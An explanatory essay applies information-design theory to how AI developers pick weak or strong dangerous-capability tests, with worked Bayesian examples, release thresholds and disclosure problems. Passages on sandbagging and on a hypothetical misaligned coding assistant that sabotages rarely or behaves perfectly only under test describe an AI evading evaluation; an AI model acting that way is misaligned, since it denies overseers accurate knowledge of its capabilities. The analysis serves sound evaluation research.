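# When AI developers prefer weak or strong tests of dangerous capabilities: what information-design models predict

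## Capability tests, release thresholds and what makes a test weak or strong

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would call for restrictions, such as giving real help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests on their own systems, usually before release, and several have published policies that tie the results to what they may do next. A developer therefore decides how thoroughly to test a model that it wants to release. Information design is the branch of economics that studies situations in which one party chooses what evidence will be produced and another party acts on it. Its economic models predict when a developer would rather run a test that reveals little and when it needs one that reveals a lot.

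### How a test works

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, divide the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators work out how an AI system could cause harm. They design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol instead of growing a pathogen. They try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the developer responds, for example by withholding the model or stopping its training until the risk has been dealt with. The procedure relies on the inference that a model probably lacks the dangerous capability if evaluators could not get it to do the proxy tasks, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend that inference in public.

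Tests also vary in depth. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff run automated evaluations on every covered model and set in advance the scores that would suggest trouble. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, can then decide that the automated results are enough or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert attempts to draw out harmful behaviour, laboratory studies or an assessment by outsiders. People inside the company therefore decide how strong the test is.

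Much of a test's strength comes from elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on the task) and expert time. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a case from the same year. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then supplied better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. The same model exploited 71% when allowed a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. An evaluator who stopped at the first result would have reported it accurately but greatly underestimated what the model could do.

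Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. OpenAI's policy likewise treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. To raise that bound, OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the strongest settings and best available scaffolds.

### From a result to a decision

OpenAI's policy sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High in biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit unknown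 flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

The current example is a model called Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September the company had concluded that it did, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names the model as the first to meet the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, strengthened the protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Two days later it released the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Crossing the threshold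 delayed Astra by some weeks and kept its best cyber abilities from general availability, but did not prevent its release. In October OpenAI released a cheaper model with Astra's protections. That model also meets the Critical threshold, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The article still cites the April 2025 version of the policy, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that a new one was coming.

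Law now also bears on these decisions. Through its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI aims to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. To meet those duties, OpenAI says it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and, if that risk is unacceptably high, does not deploy the model until it has reduced it. The company also allows for a safety margin, and has treated models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. More recently, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from research to employee use to public release.

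The "decision-maker" is whoever allows or refuses release after seeing the test. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides and a board committee provides oversight. Elsewhere, a regulator might make the final decision. The mathematics is the same for a regulator and a company committee, provided that the committee sticks to its published policy when the company would profit from ignoring it, which it may not do.

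### What a result does to a belief

The prior (p) is the probability that the decision-maker assigns, before testing, to the model having the dangerous capability. They might base it on the model's size or on what its predecessors could do. The posterior is the probability they assign after seeing the result.

Two numbers describe a simple test. The detection rate (e) is the probability that the test flags a model that has the capability; one minus e is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate (f) is the probability that it flags a model that lacks the capability. Poor elicitation lowers the detection rate. False alarms can come from proxy tasks that are easier than the real thing, so that a model manages the proxy and would still fail at the harm. A model "passes" when the test raises no flag. (People who work with benchmarks often use the word the other way round, for a model that did the tasks.)

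Take an imaginary Model B with a prior of 40%, and a test with a detection rate of 50% and no false alarms. Model B passes. How worried should the decision-maker still be? Picture 1,000 models in the same position, 400 of them dangerous. The test flags 200 of the dangerous ones and misses the other 200, while all 600 harmless models pass. That makes 800 passes, 200 of them dangerous, and a posterior of 25%. Bayes's rule is this count written for any numbers:

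posterior after a pass = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

posterior after a flag = pe / [pe + (1 − p)f]

With no false alarms, a flag raises the posterior to 100%, while a pass lowers it to 25%. A flag happens 20% of the time and a pass 80% of the time, so the average posterior is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%, which equals the prior. This equality holds for every test, so long as the decision-maker knows its error rates. A developer's choice of test therefore affects how far, and in which directions, the belief may move, but it cannot make the model look safer on average.

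False alarms make a flag weaker evidence of danger. Suppose Model A has a 4% prior probability of being dangerous, and its test has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Among 1,000 such models, the test flags 32 dangerous ones and 192 harmless ones, so a flag raises the probability of danger to only about 14%.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 25% is low enough to release Model B depends on the stakes. Suppose release brings a benefit of 1, releasing a dangerous model also does harm of 10, and withholding the model is worth 0. If the posterior probability of danger is q, release is worth 1 − 10q on average, which is at least zero when q is 10% or lower. Here 10% is the release threshold (t), the highest probability of danger at which the decision-maker allows unrestricted release. In general, t is the benefit of release divided by the harm from releasing a dangerous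 model.

At a threshold of 10%, Model B stays unreleased even after passing its test, while Model A could be released without any test. A model is presumed safe if its prior is at or below the threshold and presumed dangerous if its prior is above it.

The derivation counts the gain of 1 whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If a dangerous release brought only the loss of 10, the threshold would be one in eleven, about 9%. The loss of 10 is an average, the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that someone uses this model to cause it. OpenAI's policy reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The chance that someone causes such harm is much harder to estimate than the size of the harm, so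 the 10 is only an illustration.

The High and Critical levels define "dangerous" by describing abilities, whereas the release threshold is a probability that measures how much doubt about those abilities a decision-maker will accept. OpenAI treats a level as crossed when it cannot rule that out, which suggests a low release threshold, surely well under one half, though the company gives no figure.

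### Ranking tests by strength

A test is weak if its results change beliefs only a little, and strong if they change beliefs a lot. A test's difficulty is a poor guide to its strength. If the tasks are so hard that every model fails, the test flags nothing, and if they are so easy that every model succeeds, it flags everything. Either way, e equals f and the posterior equals the prior, so the test is uninformative. A perfect test, with e at 100% and f at zero, shows with certainty whether a model has the capability.

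The statistician David Blackwell defined an exact comparison for the tests in between. One test is weaker than another if its result can be produced by adding random noise to the other's result, without testing the model again. For example, Model B's test has a 50% detection rate and no false alarms, which is equivalent to running a perfect test and discarding each flag with 50% probability. Similarly, a test with 30% detection is weaker than one with 50% if neither raises false alarms. Extra elicitation therefore makes a test stronger in Blackwell's sense when it raises the detection rate without changing the false alarm rate. It may not do so if evaluators draw out abilities that no attacker could, because some of their flags are then false alarms about misuse.

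*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a proof of Blackwell's theorem, which shows that this definition is equivalent to two other conditions. The first is that a stronger test is at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever their stakes. The second is that, from any prior, a stronger test spreads the posteriors further around their common average (its posteriors dominate in the convex order). This condition matters most for a developer, whose payoff depends on the posterior.

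Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked. Suppose two tests are available in Model B. The conclusive-flag test, described above, detects half of the dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The conclusive-pass test detects every dangerous model but also flags half of the harmless ones. Adding noise cannot turn either test into the other. A noisy version of the conclusive-flag test would catch every dangerous model only if it flagged everything, and a noisy version of the conclusive-pass test would avoid all false alarms only if it flagged nothing.

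| For Model B (prior 40%) | Conclusive-flag test | Conclusive-pass test |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior after a pass | 25% | 0% |
| Posterior after a flag | 100% | 57% |
| Average value to the decision-maker if a dangerous release costs 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average value to the decision-maker if a dangerous release costs 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the loss from a dangerous release is 10, the conclusive-flag test has no value to the decision-maker, because Model B stays above the threshold even if it passes. The conclusive-pass test clears 300 models in 1,000, all of them harmless. If the loss is 2, the threshold rises to 50% and the conclusive-flag test becomes the better one. It lets through 800 models, 200 of them dangerous, for a net gain of 400, against 300 for the conclusive-pass test.

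Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when a model is either dangerous or not, two tests can be compared by their detection and false-alarm rates alone. One test is stronger than another if its detection rate is at least as high at every false-alarm rate, where the evaluator may use coin tosses to reach rates in between. With no false alarms, the conclusive-flag test detects 50% of dangerous models and the conclusive-pass test detects none. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, they detect 75% and 100%, so neither test is stronger than the other.

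Both kinds of test appear in arguments about real evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model that succeeds at a task has shown it can do at least that much, while failure is poor evidence that it cannot, so flags are conclusive and passes are doubtful. OpenAI says some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Both could be right about different tests. Success on a realistic version of the whole harmful task is a trustworthy flag, and failure on an easy proxy that any dangerous model could complete is a trustworthy pass. But the pass is trustworthy only if evaluators have fully elicited the model's capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when evaluators have done so.

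### Weak tests, false reports and models that hold back

A weak test, in the information-design sense, does not mislead a decision-maker who knows its detection rate. If that rate is 50%, the decision-maker calculates a posterior of 25% for Model B and refuses release. Misreporting is deceptive because the decision-maker then relies on a false rate. If the developer runs the same test but claims a detection rate of 90%, the decision-maker calculates a posterior of about 6% and allows release, although the true figure is still 25%. Suppressing a flag would do similar damage.

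A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI defines it as an ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. The developer may be as unaware of it as everyone else. If Model B's evaluators believe that they detect half of dangerous models, but sandbagging means they detect only a quarter, they will put the probability that the model is dangerous after a pass at 25% when it should be 33%. OpenAI plans to use elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to make a conservative upper estimate of the model's true capabilities.

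Information-design models assume that the developer openly chooses a weak or strong test, and that the decision-maker knows what the test was and sees its unaltered result. These assumptions do not fully hold in practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information, and that public information rarely lets outsiders tell whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. A company that makes only a half-hearted effort to elicit a model's capabilities but describes the work as thorough has both chosen a weak test and misreported it, and it is hard for outsiders to distinguish the weak testing from the misreporting.

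## How to find the test a developer would choose

A developer can choose among many tests, which differ in how far they might move the decision-maker's belief and how likely each shift is. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a general method for finding the test that best serves whoever chooses it.

The model has two people, a sender who chooses a test and a receiver who acts on its result. Kamenica (2019) describes the order of events in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. Both people begin with the same prior about some fact. The sender picks a test, and the receiver sees which one he picked. Chance then determines the fact, and the test produces a result that depends on it. The receiver sees the result, works out her posterior by Bayes's rule and takes the action she then thinks best. The sender cannot pay her or change what she gains from each action, so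 he can influence her only through the information the test provides. Since he chooses the test before he knows the fact, his choice reveals nothing about it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the model with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge gains 1 from a correct verdict and nothing from a wrong one, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor gains 1 from any conviction. Both initially think guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run.

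If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. His best choice lies between these. It incriminates every guilty defendant and, by design, three in seven innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, it incriminates all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she therefore believes that guilt is exactly 50% likely, and she convicts. She convicts 600 of the 1,000 defendants, although she knows that 700 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

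No investigation could lead to a conviction more than 60% of the time. A conviction requires a posterior probability of guilt of at least 50%, and the posteriors must average 30%, so at most 60% of them can be that high.

The prosecutor's best investigation never clears a guilty defendant. If it did, he could move that person into the incriminated group, which would make the group larger and the evidence against its members stronger. The best investigation also leaves the judge only barely convinced when she convicts. If she were more convinced, the prosecutor could add more innocent people to the group and still get his convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both points. Under the best test, the receiver takes the action the sender likes least only when she is certain it is right. When the test leaves her uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, except in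 some special cases.

The judge gains nothing from this. She reaches the right verdict on 700 defendants, the 300 guilty and the 400 cleared, which is the same number she would get right if she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. The example assumes that she convicts when she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to incriminate slightly fewer innocent people and would lose almost no convictions.

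### Choosing beliefs instead of tests

The average posterior always equals the prior, as the example of Model B showed. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors, with the probability of each, Bayes plausible if it has this property. They prove that for every Bayes-plausible set, some test produces exactly those posteriors, so Bayes's rule puts no other constraint on them.

This makes the sender's problem much smaller. He need not search through every possible combination of witnesses and forensic tests. He can decide which beliefs he would like the receiver to end up with, check that they average to the prior, and then work backwards to the test:

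probability of a result when a fact holds = (posterior for that fact after the result × how often the result occurs) / prior for that fact

Suppose the developer of Model B, with its prior of 40%, wants the decision-maker to end up at 20% half the time and at 60% the other half. Those beliefs average 40%, matching the prior, so a suitable test exists. Its detection rate is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 75%, and its false-alarm rate is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.6, or about 33%. No test could leave the decision-maker at 5% half the time and at 60% the other half, because those beliefs average 32.5%.

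### The concave closure

The sender still has to decide which beliefs to aim for. The payoff curve shows the sender's expected payoff at each posterior belief, given how the receiver would act on it. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 if the probability of guilt is below 50% and 1 if it is 50% or higher.

A test with two results gives two points on the payoff curve. Its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining them, so the best test is the one whose line is highest there. The greatest heights at all possible priors form the concave closure, which is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff curve. It is shaped like a string pulled tight over the payoff curve.

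For the prosecutor, the string rises in a straight line from 0 when the probability of guilt is 0% to 1 when it is 50%, then stays flat. At the prior of 30%, its height is 0.6. The sloping part touches the payoff curve at 0% and 50%, the two posteriors that his best investigation produces. His gain from investigating is the gap between the string and the curve at the prior, and if there is no gap there, no test can help him. When the fact has only two possible values, a test with more than two results cannot do better than the best two-result test.

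The method is older than its use in persuasion. From 1966 to 1968 the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency employed a group of economists including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. The group worried, among other things, that the American negotiators' strategy over a series of conferences might reveal to the Russians what the American arsenal contained. Aumann and Maschler studied an infinitely repeated game in which only one player knows which of two games is being played. They solved it by taking the concave closure, a step they called concavification. By Kamenica's account, their idea stayed within the theory of repeated games for about half a century, until economists built models in which someone explicitly chooses the information.

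In the simplest cases, the payoff curve is either concave or convex throughout. If it is concave, every line between two of its points lies on or below it, so the developer does best with no test. If it is convex, every such line lies on or above it and the line joining its two ends is the highest, so the developer does best with a perfect test. Suppose Model B's developer needs no one's permission to release it and cares only about sales, which fall smoothly as the public's posterior probability of danger, q, rises. If sales are 1 − q², a slight suspicion drives few customers away and many leave only when danger becomes likely, so the curve is concave. If sales are (1 − q)², a slight suspicion already drives many away, and the curve is convex.

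| Average sales for Model B (prior 40%) | No test | Test that detects half of dangerous models, no false alarms | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave curve, 1 − q² | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Convex curve, (1 − q)² | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The same company with the same model would avoid testing in one market and pay for the best test available in the other.

### The developer's payoff curve

Everything so far is published theory, or arithmetic that illustrates it. Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote about prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople, so applying their theory to an AI developer requires assuming a payoff curve for the developer. The simplest assumption is that the developer gets 1 if the decision-maker allows release and 0 if not, whether or not the model is dangerous. The payoff curve is then 1 for every posterior up to the release threshold t, and 0 above it.

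This curve is the mirror image of the prosecutor's. The prosecutor needs the judge to think the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If t is 10%, the developer needs the decision-maker to think the model is at least 90% likely to be harmless.

Up to t, the curve is already at its maximum of 1, so the closure is 1 as well. Above t, the highest line starts at the corner of the curve, where the posterior is t and the payoff 1, and falls to the point where danger is certain and the payoff 0. Between those points it drops by 1 over a distance of 1 − t, so at a prior of p it has fallen by (p − t)/(1 − t). That leaves

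closure = 1 if p ≤ t, and (1 − p)/(1 − t) if p > t.

The argument that limited the prosecutor to a 60% chance of conviction confirms this answer. A model is released only if the probability that it is harmless is at least 1 − t after the test. Averaged over all possible test results, that probability is 1 − p, so the chance of release cannot exceed (1 − p)/(1 − t).

For Model A, at 4%, the closure is 1. The developer already has that chance of release without testing, so a test cannot help when a model is presumed safe. For Model B, at 40%, the closure is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, compared with no chance of release without a test and a 60% chance with a perfect one. The developer of a model presumed dangerous therefore does best with a test whose pass lowers the belief just to the threshold.

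The theorems determine the closure once the curve is fixed, so the closure can be wrong only if the curve or the model's premises are wrong. The curve is too simple. It leaves out what a developer might gain from a reputation for powerful models, what it might lose in court and what testing costs. It also treats release as all or nothing, although OpenAI released Astra and limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

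### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that both sides share a prior and that the sender knows nothing extra when he picks the test. AI developers watch their AI models throughout training and have probably formed a view before the formal tests begin. Kamenica points out that a school may know every student's ability and still fit the model, since what matters is that its grading policy is public. But if the school sets the policy after seeing the abilities, it needs so many students that nobody is in doubt about the overall mix. A developer with one AI model to release has no such population. If it tries several benchmarks privately and then proposes one, the proposal is evidence of what it saw, and the decision-maker should treat it that way. Disagreement about the prior also changes the choice of test, even if nobody hides anything.

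The receiver must also see which test the sender chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that their commitment assumption is strong, but argue that it is weaker than it looks. Their clearest example is medical research, where major journals consider a randomised trial only if its organisers registered it before enrolling anyone, and drug companies submit their trial designs to the regulator in advance. They also answer the worry that a sender who has promised a partial test would quietly keep investigating, because a sender who uses the best test never wants to. Once the prosecutor has an incriminating result, the judge will convict, so further investigation could only undermine the conviction. If the test clears the defendant, he is certainly innocent, so there is nothing more to find.

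A registry works well for a clinical trial because the design can be written on a form, with entries such as the number of patients and the outcome measured. For a capability test, the form would have to record the elicitation effort, which is much harder to specify in advance or check afterwards. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) models a receiver who cannot see the sender's test and observes only how often each message occurs, so the sender can swap the test for any other that produces the same frequencies. A developer that gains equally from every release has no reason to swap tests to get a better outcome, since the same number of models would pass. But it might do so to save money, because an evaluator who flagged models at random, at the right rate, would produce the same record at almost no cost.

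A developer that hands the test to an outside auditor may still be unable to get the test it wants. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu, 2026) studies a principal who wants to influence a receiver but must rely on an intermediary, who privately chooses how thoroughly to investigate and bears the cost. The principal can base payment only on what the receiver does. Some tests are then impossible to obtain under any payment scheme, and others cost more than they would if the principal ran them directly. If the principal and the intermediary rank all tests alike, a flat fee is enough.

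The next premise is that the receiver learns the true result. Under the Supreme Court ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, the prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and he is glad to report the rest. A developer is glad to report a pass, so an equivalent rule would have to make it disclose flags. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the premise can be relaxed somewhat. The possible outcomes are the same if the sender sees the result privately and may withhold some or all of it, as long as he cannot lie about what he does report and the receiver knows which test he ran. Intuitively, a sender with good news would publish it, so the receiver treats silence as bad news.

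According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a statement that only says a review took place gives the public no information about its findings. The paper also describes an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the outside evaluators' report but still require it to disclose the engagement's purpose and dates. The statement is uninformative if the two sides agree before the work starts to publish nothing else. But if the developer decides what to publish after reading the findings, a blocked report is a good reason for suspicion, at least for a reader who knows what the evaluators were testing for.

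Extra tests are harder to deal with when nobody knows about them. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) let the sender run a public test and then private ones, from which he reports only what suits him. If the receiver knew how many private tests he could run, he could prove he was hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and publishing them all. If she doesn't know, the outcome depends on whether his best public test leaves her with a belief at which he would gain by revealing the truth. It doesn't in the prosecutor's case, or for a developer with the simple payoff curve, because after a pass the developer already has its release and after a flag the danger is certain. So in this game the developer of Model B can still get its two-thirds chance of release in at least one equilibrium, and its chance is between 60% and two-thirds in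 every equilibrium.

This breaks down when the decision-maker has a third option. Suppose she can refuse release, allow limited access or allow general release, and the best public test sometimes leads her to allow limited access. The developer could then privately run a perfect test and publish the result only if the model proved harmless. It would win general release for harmless models and hope to keep limited access for dangerous ones. A decision-maker who suspects this will think worse of a model whose developer stays silent. Dai and colleagues prove that if she is uncertain enough about how many tests the sender can run, he gets less than his full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium. This case is probably the more realistic one, since developers do offer limited access.

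Drug companies, the standard example of commitment, don't always honor it either. Dai and colleagues cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the American authorities. Sponsors met the one-year deadline for about 41% of them. Merck delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* argues from the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals that AI companies, too, often control how information about risk is produced and who sees it, and may have reasons to prevent, hide or distort it.

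Penalties for false declarations can make companies more honest. In a simulation in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a company that wants its AI system certified declares how the system's use will divide among eight contexts, some riskier than others. With no penalty for a false declaration, the company declared truthfully in only 2.4% of 500 simulated worlds, and the rate of certification unsupported by the real pattern of use was about 46%. A heavy enough penalty cut that rate to 0.2%, the same as under truthful declarations. Such a penalty requires that somebody can later observe the real pattern of use, which for a catastrophic capability might be possible only after a catastrophe.

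Finally, the model assumes that the sender can choose any test, including a perfect one. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this harmless, because one can redefine the fact in question as whatever the most informative available test would show. This is correct, but for an AI developer the redefined fact can differ from whether the system has the dangerous capability. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It mentions a system that would explain how to build a bomb if asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after release.

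Suppose the best available test for Model B detects 80% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms. Among 1,000 such models, it misses 80 dangerous ones, which pass along with 600 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore still has about a 12% chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold, so the decision-maker refuses release whatever the result. The developer's chance of release falls from two-thirds to zero. Redefining the fact as "the best test would flag this model" keeps the theorem valid but changes the decision-maker's stakes. Even when she is sure that the best test would not flag the model, releasing it is worth 1 − 10 × 0.118, or about −0.18, to her. The formula for the closure above t therefore holds only if a good enough test exists. Model A's developer needs no test, so the closure below t is unaffected.

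Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any alternative in which he communicates with the same receiver under weaker commitment. The concave closure therefore still gives an upper limit on what a developer can gain by choosing its test, even if the developer cannot bind itself to a test or to an honest report.

### Applications to AI

Most papers that apply persuasion models to AI treat someone other than the developer as the sender. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies how well off a human user can still be when an AI system knows more than she does and chooses what to tell her to serve its own objective. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to build a benchmark of how well language models change opinions. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues come closer because they include AI auditors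 among their examples of intermediaries, but their theorems are about intermediaries in general, and they do not model a capability test.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, call for researchers to apply mechanism design and information design to AI evaluation. In their examples, the strategic player is the AI. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times, deploys it only if it sees no sabotage, and then uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant that cannot tell tests from real use, and gains nothing from honest work, does best by sabotaging about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and, if deployed, plants ten vulnerabilities on average. If it can always tell the difference, it behaves perfectly in every test, and the tests are uninformative. The strength of the test thus depends partly on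 the system being tested, as it does with sandbagging. One technical obstacle, they note, is that existing work on sequential information design assumes that players remember their earlier moves, whereas an AI that cannot tell whether it has already been tested does not.

Other papers start from the regulator's side. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), the regulator sets the test's error rates and charges a fee, and model providers then decide whether to enter the market. In *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, an evaluator randomises its tasks so that developers with private benchmarks cannot specialise in what they expect it to measure. In both papers, someone else imposes the test on the developer. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models dangerous-capability tests and the value of their results. It warns that competition between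 developers could expose testing to perverse incentives, but the developers in its model do not choose a test strategically.

None of these papers works out which dangerous-capability test a developer would pick. The concave closure for the release decision is a short step from Kamenica and Gentzkow, and a reader can check it by hand, but it is not a published result about AI. Evidence on whether real senders behave as the general theory predicts is also limited. Economists have run several laboratory experiments, but according to *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) there is little empirical work outside the laboratory. That paper provides a way to check whether persuasion could explain a pattern of receivers' choices, without assuming what the sender wants. Applying it to AI would require many comparable release decisions.

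## When a model is presumed safe, the developer prefers a weak test

Model A's prior probability of being dangerous is 4%, below the 10% threshold, so the decision-maker would approve its release without a test. A perfect test would lower the chance of release to 96%, because she would refuse the model if it proved dangerous. Any test result that raised her estimate of the danger above 10% would block a release that was otherwise certain.

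Kamenica and Gentzkow's general condition is that a sender can gain from a test only if the sender might learn something they would rather share than let the receiver act on the prior. Model A's developer has nothing to gain by sharing even proof that the model is harmless, so an uninformative test is optimal for the developer.

The result holds even if a developer cannot commit to a test in advance. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows this with a model applied to drug approval. A company pays for research as it goes along, every finding becomes public at once, and the company can ask the regulator for approval only once. The company values evidence only as a way to persuade the regulator, so it stops when the evidence is just sufficient for approval. If the regulator would already approve the product without research, the company applies at once and does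 none, even though it never promised to limit its testing.

### Which tests the developer can accept

In the model, the developer gets the same payoff at every posterior up to the 10% threshold, so it is indifferent among all tests whose worst result leaves the belief at or below that threshold. These options include having no test, but also some fairly informative tests. This supports a narrower claim than people often make. For example, Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* lists structural incentives that favour less helpful evaluations among the threats to evaluations' place in AI policy.

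The limit on how telling a flag may be is easiest to find with odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. Model A starts at odds of 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. The threshold of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies the odds by e/f, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. A flag therefore cannot block release if

e/f ≤ [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p]

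For Model A, the right-hand side is 24/9, or about 2.67. The decision-maker will still release the model after a flag if a dangerous model is at most 2.67 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one.

Suppose a test has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a ratio of 2. Among 1,000 models like A, it flags 24 of the 40 dangerous ones and 288 of the 960 harmless ones. A flag raises the probability of danger from 4% to 24/312, or 7.7%, and a pass lowers it to 2.3%, but the decision-maker releases the model in both cases.

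Even a test that never misses a dangerous model can leave the decision unchanged. The conclusive-pass test flags every dangerous model and half of the harmless ones. Its ratio is also 2, so a flag again raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 7.7%. The test proves 480 models in 1,000 harmless, but the decision-maker would have released those anyway. The same test was worth 0.3 to her for Model B.

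Past the limit, the developer's loss jumps, but it does not rise steadily as the test gets stronger. A test with 80% detection and 20% false alarms has a ratio of 4, so a flag raises the belief that a model is dangerous to about 14%. The test flags 224 models in 1,000, which lowers the chance of release to 77.6%, far below the 96% under a perfect test. The worst test for the developer catches every dangerous model and flags slightly under 37.5% of the harmless ones. A flag then raises the belief to just over 10%, and the chance of release falls to about 60%.

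So a developer that had to choose between the 80/20 test and a perfect one would prefer the perfect one. The decision-maker would too, because Model A is worth 0.60 to her on average if it is released untested (1 − 10 × 0.04), about 0.70 with the 80/20 test, and 0.96 with the perfect test. The developer wants to avoid flags that change her decision, and a false alarm that changes it is a pure loss to the developer.

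The 0.36 that the decision-maker forgoes when nobody tests Model A comes from the 40 dangerous models in 1,000, each of which costs her a net 9 when released. Both her loss and the developer's room for manoeuvre depend on the prior:

| Prior | Highest likelihood ratio at which a flag cannot block release | Fall in the developer's chance of release with a perfect test | Decision-maker's gain from a perfect test |
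|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 1 point | 0.09 |
| 4% | 2.67 | 4 points | 0.36 |
| 8% | 1.28 | 8 points | 0.72 |

### Poor elicitation and loose proxies

A test may pose little threat to Model A's release because the evaluators put little effort into elicitation and so seldom find anything. Another test may find plenty, but on a task so loosely related to the harm that the findings don't show whether the model could cause it.

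Suppose poor elicitation leaves a test with a detection rate of 5% and no false alarms. A flag then proves that a model is dangerous, but the test flags only 2 models in 1,000. The developer's chance of release falls only to 99.8%, so it has only a slight reason to object to the test. The decision-maker's average payoff rises only from 0.60 to 0.618. Project Naptime's results with GPT-4 Turbo showed how much a poor set-up can miss, and *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* similarly criticizes companies for not testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task.

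When a test measures a danger only loosely, a sceptic can dismiss a positive result. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay from 2024, describes an imaginary chief executive responding to a series of biology tests. The UK AI Safety Institute had found that leading models answered hard questions as well as doctoral students who had an hour for each question and could look things up. The executive can reply that recalling facts is very different from growing a virus. A benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory protocols comes closer, but the executive can object that a layperson might not know what to ask, or might lack the manual skill to act on the answer. A study in a real laboratory would invite further objections. At each stage, a model that fails is probably safe, but passing the test doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

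The troubleshooting benchmark has both faults. Models scored well below doctoral level on it, but only the human participants could use tools.

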